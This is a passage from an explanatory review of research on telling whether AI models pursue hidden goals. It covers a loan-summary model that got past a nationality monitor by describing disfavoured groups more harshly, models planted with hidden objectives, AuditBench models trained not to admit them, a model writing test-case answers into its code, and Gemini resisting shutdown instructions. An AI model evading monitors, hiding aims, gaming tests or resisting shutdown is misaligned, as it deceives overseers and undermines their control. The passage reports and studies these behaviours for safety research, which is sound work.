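A language model that processed loan applications presents the same problem. It wrote summaries of the applications, and another copy of the model used them to decide who should get a loan. The researchers rewarded the system for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to deceive the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think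 it more likely that the model had acquired a reflex to describe some nationalities more harshly, because the training was so narrow. We could check by telling the model that the monitor now penalises critical language instead, and seeing whether its summaries change without further training.

Role-play makes attribution harder still. Researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in a fictional situation that encourages it. A model that lies there may have the goal of misleading someone, or it may be playing the part it thinks the user asked for. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts an answer it gave in another conversation may seem to be lying when it is honestly reporting its new belief. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in closely related situations that differ in what the model has reason to believe.

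### Systematic and inconsistent errors

The experiments so far compare one goal with another. But a system can also fail in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent by asking it the same question many times. They divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

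Suppose we want a system to stop at cell 5 of a long corridor, and we measure its error as the square of its distance from that cell. Three systems might do this:

| Where it stops | Average cell | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cell 8 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Cell 5 or 8, equally often | 6.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Cell 2 or 8, equally often | 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

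The system that always stops at cell 8 behaves as if it had the wrong goal. The one that stops sometimes at cell 2 and sometimes at cell 8 makes errors just as large, but they cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues applied related measures to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 answers to each. They tested three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, along with Qwen3 models of different sizes. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of their error. This was not only because harder questions take longer. Among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were less consistent, though about as accurate.

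Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors appeared less consistent, though the trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't fit the pursuit of any stable goal.

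Variation between samples is good evidence against treating every mistake as a sign of a hidden aim. In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked about disconnection and gave a different response in nearly every sample. Someone who saw only one response might have thought it revealed a settled attitude to shutdown.

But inconsistent behaviour can also serve a single goal. The system that stops at cell 2 or 8 might have the goal of being exactly three cells from cell 5, on either side. It would achieve this goal every time and still get the maximum error-incoherence score. A saboteur who wants a program to fail may also break it in a different way each day. A consistent error doesn't prove that a system has a goal either, since a faulty motor could make a robot overshoot by three cells every time.

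A defender of a one-goal theory can also attribute the inconsistency to lack of skill. An experiment by Hägele and colleagues fits this defence. They trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. One aim can therefore explain a model's average behaviour, but if its individual failures come from noise, the defender has to admit that the aim does not explain them.

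The conclusion also may not extend to systems with badly chosen rewards. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers and expect systematic error to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. A system can fail systematically even when the reward is right, as the CoinRun agents did when they kept running past the coin.

### Looking inside a model and reading its reasoning

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. In the replication of the hidden-objective model, Sheshadri and colleagues used a tool that splits this activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable topics. One feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films, told users to vote or gave a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the behaviours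 had a common source, which is hard to learn from the model's answers alone.

This does not show that the common element was a desire to please reward models. Before the special training, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they picked out the feature, and they are not sure it would have helped someone who did not know. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether all the behaviours disappear together.

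In *AuditBench*, tools that work on a model's internals helped with some models and not others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in eight of 16 when it could also see the model's features. But a tool that gathered the model's continuations of many different texts led to success in 15 of 16. In another case, the features pointed clearly to programming problems, but the investigator never worked out that the model was writing the answers to test cases directly into its code. One method of altering a model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this method often made models admit to faults they did not have.

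Models' statements about themselves are no more reliable. Anthropic reports that before researchers trained the *AuditBench* models not to admit their hidden behaviours, models that had learned from example conversations admitted them in response to about 9 per cent of test prompts. Models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour did so in response to about 51 per cent. A model may therefore have a behaviour that it seldom admits to, and how often it admits to it depends partly on whether its training data described the behaviour.

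Researchers can still use a model's written reasoning to decide what to test. Whenever Gemini was told to allow shutdown and did not comply, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish its task or save its progress. The DeepMind team tested this explanation by predicting that the resistance would stop if the instructions settled which task came first, and it did. Smith and colleagues think it is reasonable to rely on written reasoning when labelling deception in current models, but warn that this may not be enough in future.

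There is still good reason to look inside models, because Bellot and colleagues proved that we cannot infer from behaviour alone how much harm a system expects its decisions to cause, even if the system is competent. But any method of reading goals from internal activity needs checking too. Rajcic and Søgaard note that researchers develop such methods on examples of systems that pursue goals and hope that the results carry over to other systems. To check this, we would need systems whose goals we already know. Researchers can plant a goal, as Marks and his colleagues did, but Smith and colleagues argue that it is about as hard to establish the motives and beliefs of a specially trained model as those of an ordinary one. A detector might therefore succeed on every planted example because it picks up traces of that training, and fail on a model that acquired its goal in some other way.
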